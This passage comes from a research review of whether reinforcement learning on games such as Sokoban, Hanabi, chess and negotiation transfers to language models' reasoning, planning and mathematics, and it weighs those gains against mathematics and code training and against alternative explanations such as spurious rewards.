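| Sokoban training | Test prompt | Sokoban, six-by-six | Blocksworld in English | Blocksworld as a table | WebShop |
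|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reasoning, then actions | 11.3 | 64.7 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| With reasoning | Reasoning, then actions | 24.2 | 64.1 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| None | Actions only | 21.1 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 37.9 |
| With reasoning | Actions only | 19.5 | 44.9 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Without reasoning | Actions only | 24.6 | 44.9 | 13.5 | 43.8 |

The untrained model succeeded at 37.9 per cent of WebShop tasks when it answered directly, but at only 7.0 per cent when it had to reason first. Sokoban training raised the score with reasoning to 19.1 per cent, which closed less than half of the 30.9-point gap. Among models that answered directly, the largest gain was 5.9 points, or 15 purchases out of 256, which could be chance. Even on Sokoban, the best trained score was only 3.5 points above the best untrained one.

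The gain on Blocksworld tables is more robust. The game-trained model scored 29.5 per cent, more than twice the untrained model's best score in either answer format. Hu, Huo and colleagues conclude from this in *Lmgame Bench* (ICLR 2026) that the model learned more than the answer format. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the model got better at reading questions posed as tables. The rise from 34.0 to 44.9 per cent on the English version, when the model answered directly, is better evidence of improved planning, though the untrained model scored higher still when it was allowed to reason.

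The researchers also trained one copy on GSM8K alone and another on an equal mixture of GSM8K and Sokoban. Mathematics training produced the best mathematics scores, and *lmgame-Bench* describes its effect on Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld as minimal or absent. The copy trained on the mixture scored between mathematics-only and game-only training on both mathematics and games. On GSM8K, it kept pace with the mathematics-only copy for the first 100 updates with half as many mathematics problems, then levelled off slightly lower. Sokoban might have made up for some of the missing mathematics practice, but it is at least as likely that a model starting near 90 per cent needs few problems to reach its early gains.

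### Which training tasks do the least damage

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in preliminary experiments that as a model improved at its training task, it got worse at tasks outside its training. They therefore asked which training tasks best preserve performance elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four tasks and tested it on the other three, running each experiment with three random seeds. The tasks were Sokoban, WebShop, household chores in the text world ALFWorld, and laboratory experiments in the text world SciWorld.

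Training on Sokoban led to better performance in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving between rooms and handling objects. Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in each Sokoban state and the complexity of the planning the game requires. They estimate planning complexity from how easily an untrained model reaches the goal.

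| Training task | Information in each state | Planning complexity | Performance preserved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | High |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | High |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | Medium |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | Low |

Four tasks are too few to separate the effects of these properties from those of the tasks' other differences. ALFWorld's planning score is close to those of SciWorld and Sokoban, so planning complexity can't explain why it did so much worse. The evidence that information matters is stronger, because the researchers added irrelevant details to the training states without changing the tasks, and performance on other tasks consistently improved. A model that has learned to pick out what matters from a crowded description would do better in any text environment, whether or not it plans further ahead.

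The starting models also limit what these tests can show about new skills. Llama's success rate on WebShop was near zero, so the researchers first gave it 20 updates of WebShop training, which raised the rate to 34.4 per cent. Its later WebShop scores therefore partly measure how much of that skill it kept after training on something else. Llama also could not learn Sokoban until the researchers rewrote the game's symbol grid as a list of coordinates, another sign that results depend heavily on notation.

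### The same card game through different interfaces

If notation matters this much, a model might fail at a game it has mastered when the game is presented differently. Two studies of Hanabi, a game in which players can't see their own cards, are relevant here. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) designed three interfaces for the game. The Watson interface shows the position and whatever the clues have directly revealed. Sherlock adds strategic advice, an instruction to calculate probabilities, and a list of the remaining possibilities for each hidden card. Mycroft removes the lists and requires the model to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

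Suppose a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1, and a teammate gives a clue about red. Watson shows that the second card is red. Sherlock also shows that the first card is not red, which a player using Watson has to deduce.

*Playing with Fire*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model Hanabi or only how to use one interface. The study used three interfaces with different amounts of information, probably the same three as in the following results. A model with 4 billion parameters made large gains on the information-rich interfaces it trained on, but the gains didn't carry over to a third interface that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one interface could also make the model worse at another it had already practised. A model with 120 billion parameters, which was better at Hanabi before training, improved on every interface left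 out of its training.

The researchers conclude that a model must already be fairly competent at a task before what it learns will transfer between interfaces. This may be because a model that doesn't know the game can raise its score by learning to choose cards from a supplied list, which doesn't help once the list is gone. But the larger model differed in size as well as prior skill, so its size might explain the result instead. Training two models of the same size, one of which had first learned Hanabi from examples, would separate the two explanations.

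Researchers built FIREWORKS, a set of 10,000 exercises in which a model reconstructs exactly what players of the card game Hanabi can know about hidden cards. At first, the small model solved almost none of them in one attempt. Training on FIREWORKS raised its accuracy on hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi from 15 to 37 per cent, and further training on Hanabi raised it to 61 per cent. These figures count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The model's skill at tracking hidden cards didn't transfer directly to a new interface.

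The model's replies grew longer during FIREWORKS training, which may partly explain the gain in logic, since longer reasoning can help regardless of what the model has learned about cards. Training on FIREWORKS also sped up later training. When the researchers later rewarded the model for both tracking cards and rating moves, the copy trained on FIREWORKS needed about half as many updates to reach the same level of reward as the copy without that training.

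Ramesh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Hanabi, and found that the gains transferred to another game. They rewarded the model for matching a stronger language model's ratings of possible moves in recorded positions, rather than for its score in the game. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points out of 25 with Sherlock and by 6.6 with Mycroft. They then tested it on the Group Guessing Game, in which ten copies of a model have up to 50 rounds to choose numbers that add up to a hidden target. In each round, the copies choose without seeing each other's numbers, and the group learns only whether the sum is too high or too low.

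The trained model's groups won 73.0 and 71.5 per cent of games in two sets of 200, compared with 61.0 and 60.5 per cent for the untrained model. This is one of the better results on a multi-step task, in which a player has to revise its guess in response to what others have done. However, the study did not compare the trained model with a copy given an equal amount of other training, so general practice in following instructions may have contributed. On a multiple-choice test of reasoning about events in very long texts, the score rose from 37.2 to 43.6 per cent. The average on AIME 2025 hardly changed, going from 48.7 to 50.0.

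### What chess training failed to teach

Sokoban on a small board takes at most ten actions, so chess is a stronger test of whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model deep strategy. A model must learn this skill before it can transfer it to other tasks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each model received a position and a list of legal moves, wrote out its reasoning and chose a move.

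In one version, only the puzzle's correct move earned a reward. Training failed completely for two of the three models, plausibly because they almost never found that move. In another, a chess network that solved 95.4 per cent of such puzzles scored each move by the resulting chance of winning, so a mediocre move earned more than a blunder. Training generally worked better this way, but every model still levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved. The researchers' figure for human experts was 60 to 80 per cent.

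Hwang and colleagues first suspected that the models didn't know how to reason about chess. They fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 detailed explanations by OpenAI's o3 model and repeated the reinforcement learning. Both models wrote fuller analyses, but neither solved more puzzles, and Llama solved fewer.

The researchers then tested more basic knowledge. The models were given a position and one to five legal moves, and had to write down the resulting position, a skill they would need to compare plans three moves long. All six models, three base models and their instruction-trained versions, scored 0.0 per cent. When choosing the better of two moves, none scored above 53.7 per cent, and guessing would give about 50.

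Hwang and colleagues conclude that pretraining had given the models too little knowledge of chess, and that reinforcement learning alone can't supply it. The first claim is well supported. They cite ChessLLM, a language model that trained on 20 billion tokens of complete games and reached a rating of 1,788, about the level of a strong club player, without any search. The second claim goes beyond the evidence. AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning from random play, though with a specialised network, a search procedure and far more practice than 19,200 positions. The experiment shows that a modest amount of reinforcement learning, which is what most studies of game training use, didn't make up for missing knowledge. To teach such knowledge first, *ChessArena* (2025) uses two stages of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the first on conversations about chess rules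 and tactics.

Chess also helps explain why tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are popular training games. A small model can sometimes win them from the start, so its rewards vary and it can learn from them. But games this easy may require little planning.

### Games with hidden rules

In the experiments so far, the prompt stated the rules or the model could have learned them in pretraining. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 22 puzzle games without telling them the rules. The player draws a path across a grid and submits it, and the program highlights any cells that break a rule. The player has to work out the rule from the highlighted cells. A training episode could last up to 300 replies, with up to 16 actions in each. The model earned 1 point for each level it solved and a bonus for finishing the game, and lost a little for every reply.

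With extended reasoning switched off, as it was in training, Qwen3.8-27B solved 67 of 1,700 levels before training and 122 afterwards, counting five attempts at each of 17 games with new rules. This gain is real transfer to new rules, but the trained model still failed 93 per cent of levels. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters didn't improve even at the training games. With full reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B solved 112 levels before training. Other settings also differed in that test, but the result suggests that longer reasoning may help about as much as the training did.

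In another experiment, Ning and colleagues put the true rules in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 59.9 to 97.8 on a scale where 100 is roughly human efficiency, which suggests that its main difficulty had been discovering the rules. Qwen3.8-27B went only from 8.0 to 10.1, and general advice of the same length raised it to 9.1. It evidently had trouble finding a valid path even when given the rules, so the training gain may have come from better execution, better discovery or both.

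Tests outside the puzzles give some evidence that the trained model got better at discovery. It improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four tests of inferring rules and checking hypotheses. It gained 4.8 points at deciphering invented codes and 2.3 at choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses. It also gained 3.4 points at discovering physical laws through experiments and 6.1 at seeking evidence against its own hypotheses, but those two results are less certain. Both models used extended reasoning on these tests, so switching it on can't explain the difference between them. No copy was trained for equally long on games with known rules, so it is unclear whether hiding the rules mattered.

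### Negotiation

Negotiation is closer to open-ended strategy, because the other party has its own aims and hides some of them. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of a 4-billion-parameter model at Microsoft, each on a different task, and tested every copy on all six tasks. The tasks included dividing goods, haggling over a price, agreeing the terms of a job and scheduling a meeting.

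Training on one task improved performance on others with a similar structure, and training on a broad negotiation over several issues helped with nearly all the tasks. Training on tasks with an unusual structure didn't improve performance on any others. This may be because some of the tactics the model learned are useful only in similar tasks. For example, after training, 78 per cent of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, compared with 3 per cent before. Opening low is useful in other negotiations over price, but not for finding a free slot in a calendar.

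Hua and colleagues combined what the copies had learned into a single small model, which averaged 0.627 across the six tasks, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). Those two are older general-purpose models without such training. Hua and colleagues found that leading models tend to give in after little resistance, but direct practice can clearly correct that habit.

This is evidence about transfer from one negotiation to another, not from poker or Sokoban to negotiation. Other recent work also trains on bargaining. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses self-play on games that include trading resources, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains two Qwen3 models to bargain against a fixed, stronger model. If transfer between two kinds of negotiation depends on shared structure, training on a three-card poker game should transfer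 less to negotiation.

### How long the tested tasks are

The tests that researchers have given to game-trained models are mostly short, and the longest are themselves games.

| Test | Length |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld with three blocks | Up to 20 moves allowed, at most 4 needed |
| WebShop | Up to 10 replies and 30 actions |
| Group Guessing Game | Up to 50 rounds |
| Witness games with new rules | Up to 300 actions per level and 1,000 replies per game |

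Each level of transfer up to short reasoning problems has several tests. For planning, the tests are Blocksworld, WebShop and the text worlds in the Meta study. None of these studies gave a game-trained model a business task, such as managing stock or a budget over many simulated weeks.

Training on long tasks outside software can improve a model's performance on software tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work by the same group in which a model trained on long office tasks, none of them software engineering, improved from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. These office tasks are more like software repair than Sokoban is, because they also require a model to use several tools over many steps.

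None of these studies tests open-ended strategy, the highest level. The closest tests are Witness, which has hidden rules but no other players, and Hua and colleagues' negotiations, which involve another party with its own aims but have a fixed list of issues and a payoff that a program can calculate.

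## Comparisons of games with mathematics, code and other training domains

Training on other material might improve a model as much as the same effort spent on games. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-play raised scores on mathematics tests about 86 per cent as much as mathematics training did. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a broader test of reasoning and report a comparison in which game training did better than the alternative.

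### A hundred games and a hundred problems

Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The first played 100 GlyphBench tasks, including mazes, dungeon crawls, survival games and simplified arcade games, with each position shown as a grid of characters and a legend. This copy's average score on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1, over 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. The second copy trained on 100 difficult mathematics problems with numerical answers. The third trained on 100 programming problems and earned a reward only when its code passed every test.

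The three copies and the original model then answered 3,100 problems, three times each, from *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of programs that generate and check problems in algebra, geometry, graphs, games and other subjects.

| Training | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04 |
| Code | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for chance in which problems were on the test, but not for chance differences between training runs, because each copy of the model was trained only once. Liu and colleagues repeated self-play training three times, and the average scores had a spread of 0.5 points. If the runs here vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of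 about 0.7 points, and a lead of 1.19 could easily be due to chance.

The 100 GlyphBench tasks also offer more variety than the 100 mathematics problems, because each task is a program that generates new mazes or levels, while the problems are fixed. If the mathematics run also lasted 100 updates, the model attempted each problem about 1,000 times. Its reward rose quickly and then levelled off, as would be expected if it had learned what it could from so few problems. Specialist agents in CoinRun generalised poorly from 100 fixed levels for a similar reason. A set of several thousand mathematics problems would be a stronger baseline.

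The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also have favoured games. On an easy version of Snake, raising it from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ improved the final result from 0.587 to 0.900, while a rate of $10^{-5}$ made training collapse. Creus Castanyer and colleagues then used $5\times10^{-6}$ for games, mathematics and code, but the best rate for mathematics may be different.

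Eight of the 31 kinds of problem in the test are games. The gain over the untrained model doesn't depend on them, since the score on the other 23 rose from 48.5 to 58.1 per cent when answers could take up to about 8,000 tokens. The lead over mathematics training might depend on them, because a 4.6-point lead on the eight games alone would be enough to produce it. But game training also scored higher on algebra, graphs and ARC (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from small grids), while mathematics training scored higher on geometry and the cognition category.

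### Running out of tokens

Creus Castanyer and colleagues repeated the test with lower limits on the length of an answer, and the ranking changed.

| Approximate token limit | Untrained | After games | Gain | Games against mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 2.2 | Mathematics ahead |
| 8,000 | 44.1 | 53.3 | 9.2 | Mathematics ahead |
| 16,000 | 54.2 | 62.6 | 8.4 | No clear difference |
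| 32,000 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 7.4 | Games ahead |

At the highest token limit, the model ran out of tokens in 22.55 per cent of its replies before game training and 6.54 per cent after. The average reply shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The share of replies that finished rose by 16 percentage points, and the share that were correct rose by 7.4 points. Finishing more replies could account for the whole gain in accuracy if just under half of the newly finished replies were correct.

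If none of the cut-off replies counted as correct, the untrained model was right in about 72 per cent of the replies it finished, and the game-trained model in about 68 per cent. The checker may have accepted a few cut-off replies, so these figures are approximate. The lower figure is not a sign of worse reasoning, because the newly finished replies were probably to harder problems. But the total scores can be explained by the game-trained model using fewer tokens, without any other improvement in its reasoning. Using fewer tokens is still an improvement, because a model that solves a problem in 8,000 tokens is more useful than one that needs 40,000.

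Mathematics and code training also made replies less likely to run out of tokens, so shorter replies can explain the ranking of the three copies only if the size of this reduction differed between them. The ranking is not very firm. When a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, the mathematics-trained copy scored 74.74 per cent and the game-trained copy 74.19 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with mathematics training, game training made correct answers a little more frequent but did not increase the number of different problems the model solved.

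### Competition mathematics and software repair

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave the untrained and game-trained models 183 problems from recent mathematics competitions, four times each, with a limit of 65,500 tokens. The score was 78.55 per cent before game training and 78.42 per cent after it (a change of −0.14 points, with an interval of −2.46 to 2.19). The untrained model had little room to improve on the AIME papers, where it already scored between 85 and 90 per cent. It averaged only about 71 per cent on problems from HMMT, another competition, but game training didn't raise that score either. Few replies are likely to reach such a high token limit, so the lack of a gain fits the idea that game training helped on Reasoning Gym mainly by shortening replies.

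Software repair is the only test in the study that requires a long series of dependent actions outside a game. The model had up to 50 turns to repair each fault. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real projects, the game-trained model repaired 36 (7.2 per cent) and the untrained model 48 (9.6 per cent). On 576 faults from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the game-trained model repaired 51 and the untrained model 46. Neither difference is statistically significant.

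The training games could last up to 512 steps, so a general improvement in acting over many steps might well have appeared in these tests. However, the model repairs fewer than one fault in ten, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. The intervals rule out gains of more than about three points, but not smaller ones.

According to the paper's abstract, gains from games can transfer better than gains from mathematics or code. The advantage over mathematics appears on one collection of problems at one token limit. The advantage over code is larger, at 4.51 points, but also comes from one run on a fixed set of 100 problems.

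### Better algebra from games the model barely learned

Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer between categories of Reasoning Gym by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category each and testing them on others. The "games" are closer to the puzzles in Enigmata than to GlyphBench, because the model gives one answer and the position never changes. The table gives the scores after training on games and the best score after training on another category, among the pairs of categories they tested.

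| Test category | Untrained | After games | After another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | 52.9 (algorithms) |
| Cognition | 11.6 | 24.7 | 24.9 (logic) |
| Graphs | 19.8 | 22.5 | 28.9 (logic) |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 6.8 | 23.2 (algorithms) |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 (algebra) |

In experiments by Stojanovski and colleagues, training on games nearly doubled the algebra score, from 23.83 to 45.61. The paper prints this gain as "+21.8%", meaning percentage points. Training on algorithms raised the same score by 29.1 points. On the four tests where scores rose, another category helped at least as much as games.

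The model made very little progress at the games. In a related experiment, a copy trained on several games went from 0.0 to 3.3 per cent on a game left out of its training, which is about five correct answers in 150. The reward during game training also levelled off early. The better algebra therefore probably came from something the model learned during training other than skill at the games.

The gains may come from learning the answer format. Correct formatting earned 0.2 points and a correct answer 1 point, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the initial jump in reward to formatting. Their test results count only correct answers, but an answer in the wrong format can't count as correct. Formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the benefits were uneven. Game training barely helped with graphs and slightly lowered the ARC score.

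### Why mathematics scores are easy to raise

Performance on algebra may be easy to improve. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of training material, with 3,000 examples of each: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found much the same pattern at both sizes.

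Scores in mathematics, code and science readily improved after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, program prediction and tables improved much less unless the model had trained on the same kind of material. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so many kinds of training could bring out abilities the model already had, but that it contained far fewer logic puzzles, so the model had to learn how to solve them. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they infer what the data contained from general knowledge of the model's pretraining and don't measure it.

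Learning to follow instructions could produce a similar pattern. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its scores stopped rising, and included the larger model, which was better at following instructions from the start. But they selected the version of each model with the best average on the test tasks, so their gains are probably a little too high for every kind of training material.

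In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 40,000 questions from many subjects, excluding mathematics and code. The model became significantly better at mathematics but significantly worse on tests of medicine, law, finance and other general knowledge.

Training on science and general knowledge questions can also raise mathematics scores, so a rise after training on poker is weak evidence that poker teaches anything mathematical. The evidence would be stronger if game training improved something that other training doesn't easily improve, such as performance on logic puzzles unlike the training games, or on the hardest mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects helped much less on AIME than on easier mathematics tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' game-trained model fits this pattern, as it improved on generated algebra problems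 but not on competition problems.

Mathematics-trained models seem to do very badly on logic puzzles, but their low scores may partly reflect the format of their answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of existing models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.0 per cent on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size trained on all six subjects scored 39.4 per cent. Partly correct solutions earn credit on this test, so even guesses should score above 1 per cent, and the mathematics-trained model probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

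Training on all six subjects together matched or beat training on the tested subject alone, although the mixture contained six times as many examples. Games might therefore be more useful as part of a mixture than as a replacement for mathematics.

### Similarity between the training and the test

Hu and colleagues used 16 tests to compare 18 published models, which other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, with the models they started from. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points on tests in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the rest.

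Results varied widely around these averages. Changes within the training subject ranged from −26 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models got worse in the subject they were trained on. The median changes were smaller than the averages, at about +1.7 points within the training subject and −2.5 outside it. The models also differed in their training methods and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of subject matter.

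Hu and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on the general questions described above, with 40,000 problems each. The mathematics-trained copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 on the other tests combined. It improved at code, but both it and the code-trained copy got worse on tests of medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer when two subjects require similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question can require weighing vague or conflicting information.

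Similarity between subjects can't explain all the results. If mathematics training doesn't help with general questions because the two are too different, we wouldn't expect training on general questions to improve mathematics, but it did. Improvement may depend both on how similar the subjects are and on how easily almost any training improves the tested subject.

Transfer can also depend on how similar the training and test problems are in difficulty. Cheng and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training on a harder selection. The harder selection raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics test, from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 82.3 to 73.1. Scores on more difficult programming problems hardly differed.

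In GlyphBench, too, the largest gains were on tests that resemble the training. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, game training raised scores by 14.7 points on ARC, 12.2 on games, 8.7 on graphs and 8.2 on algebra, but by only 2.7 each on cognition and geometry. ARC puzzles and GlyphBench games are both grids written as text. The model may have become better at reading grids, as the Sokoban-trained model in *lmgame-Bench* may have become better at reading Blocksworld tables, but that would not explain the gain in algebra.

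### The same problems given to two models

The same training can improve one model and harm another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from the University of California, Berkeley, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates. The table gives some scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
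| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were under one point. Someone who tested only Qwen might have concluded that mathematics training improves planning and harms tool use, but Gemma's results showed the reverse.

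However, Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Qwen's final score on ACPBench was below Gemma's starting score, so Qwen may have been catching up on skills that Gemma already had. That doesn't explain why Qwen got worse at ToolUse, where it had more room to improve than Gemma did.

Stojanovski and colleagues found that the model family matters even among models that can follow instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on generated mathematics problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent and Llama's from 45.1 to 46.2, although Llama trained for 800 updates and Qwen for 600. Llama also gained little from self-play in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Most studies of game training use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other families.

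### A formula for selective transfer

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* includes a mathematical account of how one kind of training can help with some problems and harm others. It treats an answer as the result of two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as listing cases or applying a formula, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model picks each strategy. Under simplifying assumptions, the effect on a new problem is

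$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}.$$

Here $x'$ is the new problem, each $x_i$ is a training problem, and $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model picks strategy $z$ for problem $x$. The ratio in brackets is how much more or less common the strategy became on a training problem. The exponent $c$ measures how much that problem and the new one overlap in the model's internal representation. If $c$ is 0, training on one problem has no effect on the other.

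Suppose a model lists cases in 30 per cent of poker hands and uses a rule of thumb in the rest, and that training on poker raises the share of case listing to 60 per cent. Suppose also that, before training, the model lists cases 20 per cent of the time on a certain algebra problem and otherwise uses an algebraic rule of thumb. If we treat poker as a single training problem, the formula predicts that the trained model will list cases on the algebra problem 47 per cent of the time if the overlap is 1, 32 per cent if it is 0.5, and still 20 per cent if it is 0.

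The same change raises the model's score if listing cases solves the algebra problem and lowers it if only the other strategy works. The effect also depends on the starting model, because the formula multiplies how likely the model already was to use each strategy. A strategy that it almost never uses on algebra stays rare unless training makes it enormously more likely.

The Berkeley researchers looked for such changes in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before and after training. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But in 12.7 per cent of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. The untrained model might have used some of those strategies if given more attempts.

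Concentrating on fewer strategies can either narrow or widen the range of problems a model solves. After training, Qwen was about twice as likely to solve an AIME 2024 problem in one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts per problem it solved 25 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 27 before training. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the untrained model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

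The formula assumes a fixed list of strategies and an internal representation that training doesn't change. It also depends on the overlap $c$, which is hard to measure in a real model. It can explain why training on poker might help with one kind of algebra and harm another, but without a value for $c$ it can't predict which.

### Learning from the model's own answers

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at ICML 2026, compares more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that succeeded in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas, such as science, coding and agent planning. The researchers then trained models on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and found that the gains from reinforcement learning transferred better.

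The researchers attribute the difference to whether the model learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that it does, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from another source. They report that on-policy training transfers better whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. These are already fairly probable, so making some of them more likely requires only modest changes. Imitating another writer means changing the probability of many words and habits unrelated to mathematics. The researchers found that training on others' answers caused large changes in internal representations and outputs, while on-policy reinforcement learning largely preserved what the model did in other areas.

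In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Berkeley researchers also trained both of their models to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose to 63.0 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. But its score fell from 29.4 to 18.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 66.2 to 22.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. It may have declined more than Qwen because it was imitating a model from a different family.

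Some of this damage may come from how the tests were run. Both imitation-trained models scored 0.0 on a science test on which the original models scored 42.2 and 36.7. They are very unlikely to have forgotten all their science. They had learned to write long solutions, and the test allowed only 4,096 tokens, so they may have run out of space before answering. Imitation probably harms other abilities, but these scores exaggerate how much.

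Reinforcement learning on games is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from games it has played itself. This is an advantage over imitation. It may explain why imitating expert games helped less than self-play in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and why supervised fine-tuning on game questions lowered general scores in Tong and colleagues' study. But reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is also on-policy, so this advantage is not a reason to prefer games to mathematics.

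## Other explanations for the gains

Training on mathematics, code, science questions or games can raise scores on the same mathematics tests, so the gains may have a common cause largely unrelated to the training material. Game training may bring out reasoning abilities the model already had (elicitation). It may help the model recall test problems from its pretraining, or teach it to finish its answers in the expected format. It may also make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

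### Rewards that carry no information

If almost any reinforcement learning brings out a model's existing ability, even a meaningless reward should raise its scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 updates, varying only the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
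|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, the usual notation for a final answer | 13.8 |

The model's habit of writing code, which it had before training, explains part of the gain. In 65 per cent of its answers it wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and then guessed the output. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others only 28.0 per cent. After training with random rewards, 95.6 per cent of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have produced roughly half the gain, raising the score to about 59 per cent. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4 per cent. The same sentence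 lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

Random rewards ought not to push a model in any particular direction. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one batch of replies can change the probability of a token. Once a token's probability has risen by more than the usual limit of 20 per cent, further rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it. The reverse holds once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent.

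Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example of how clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, even when rewards are random. A token with a probability of 0.5 has clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, whose effects balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect it, so random rewards push its probability up on average.

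When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, though individual runs improved or worsened by chance. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, cites work that found the clipping bias too small to provide a signal, and it treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

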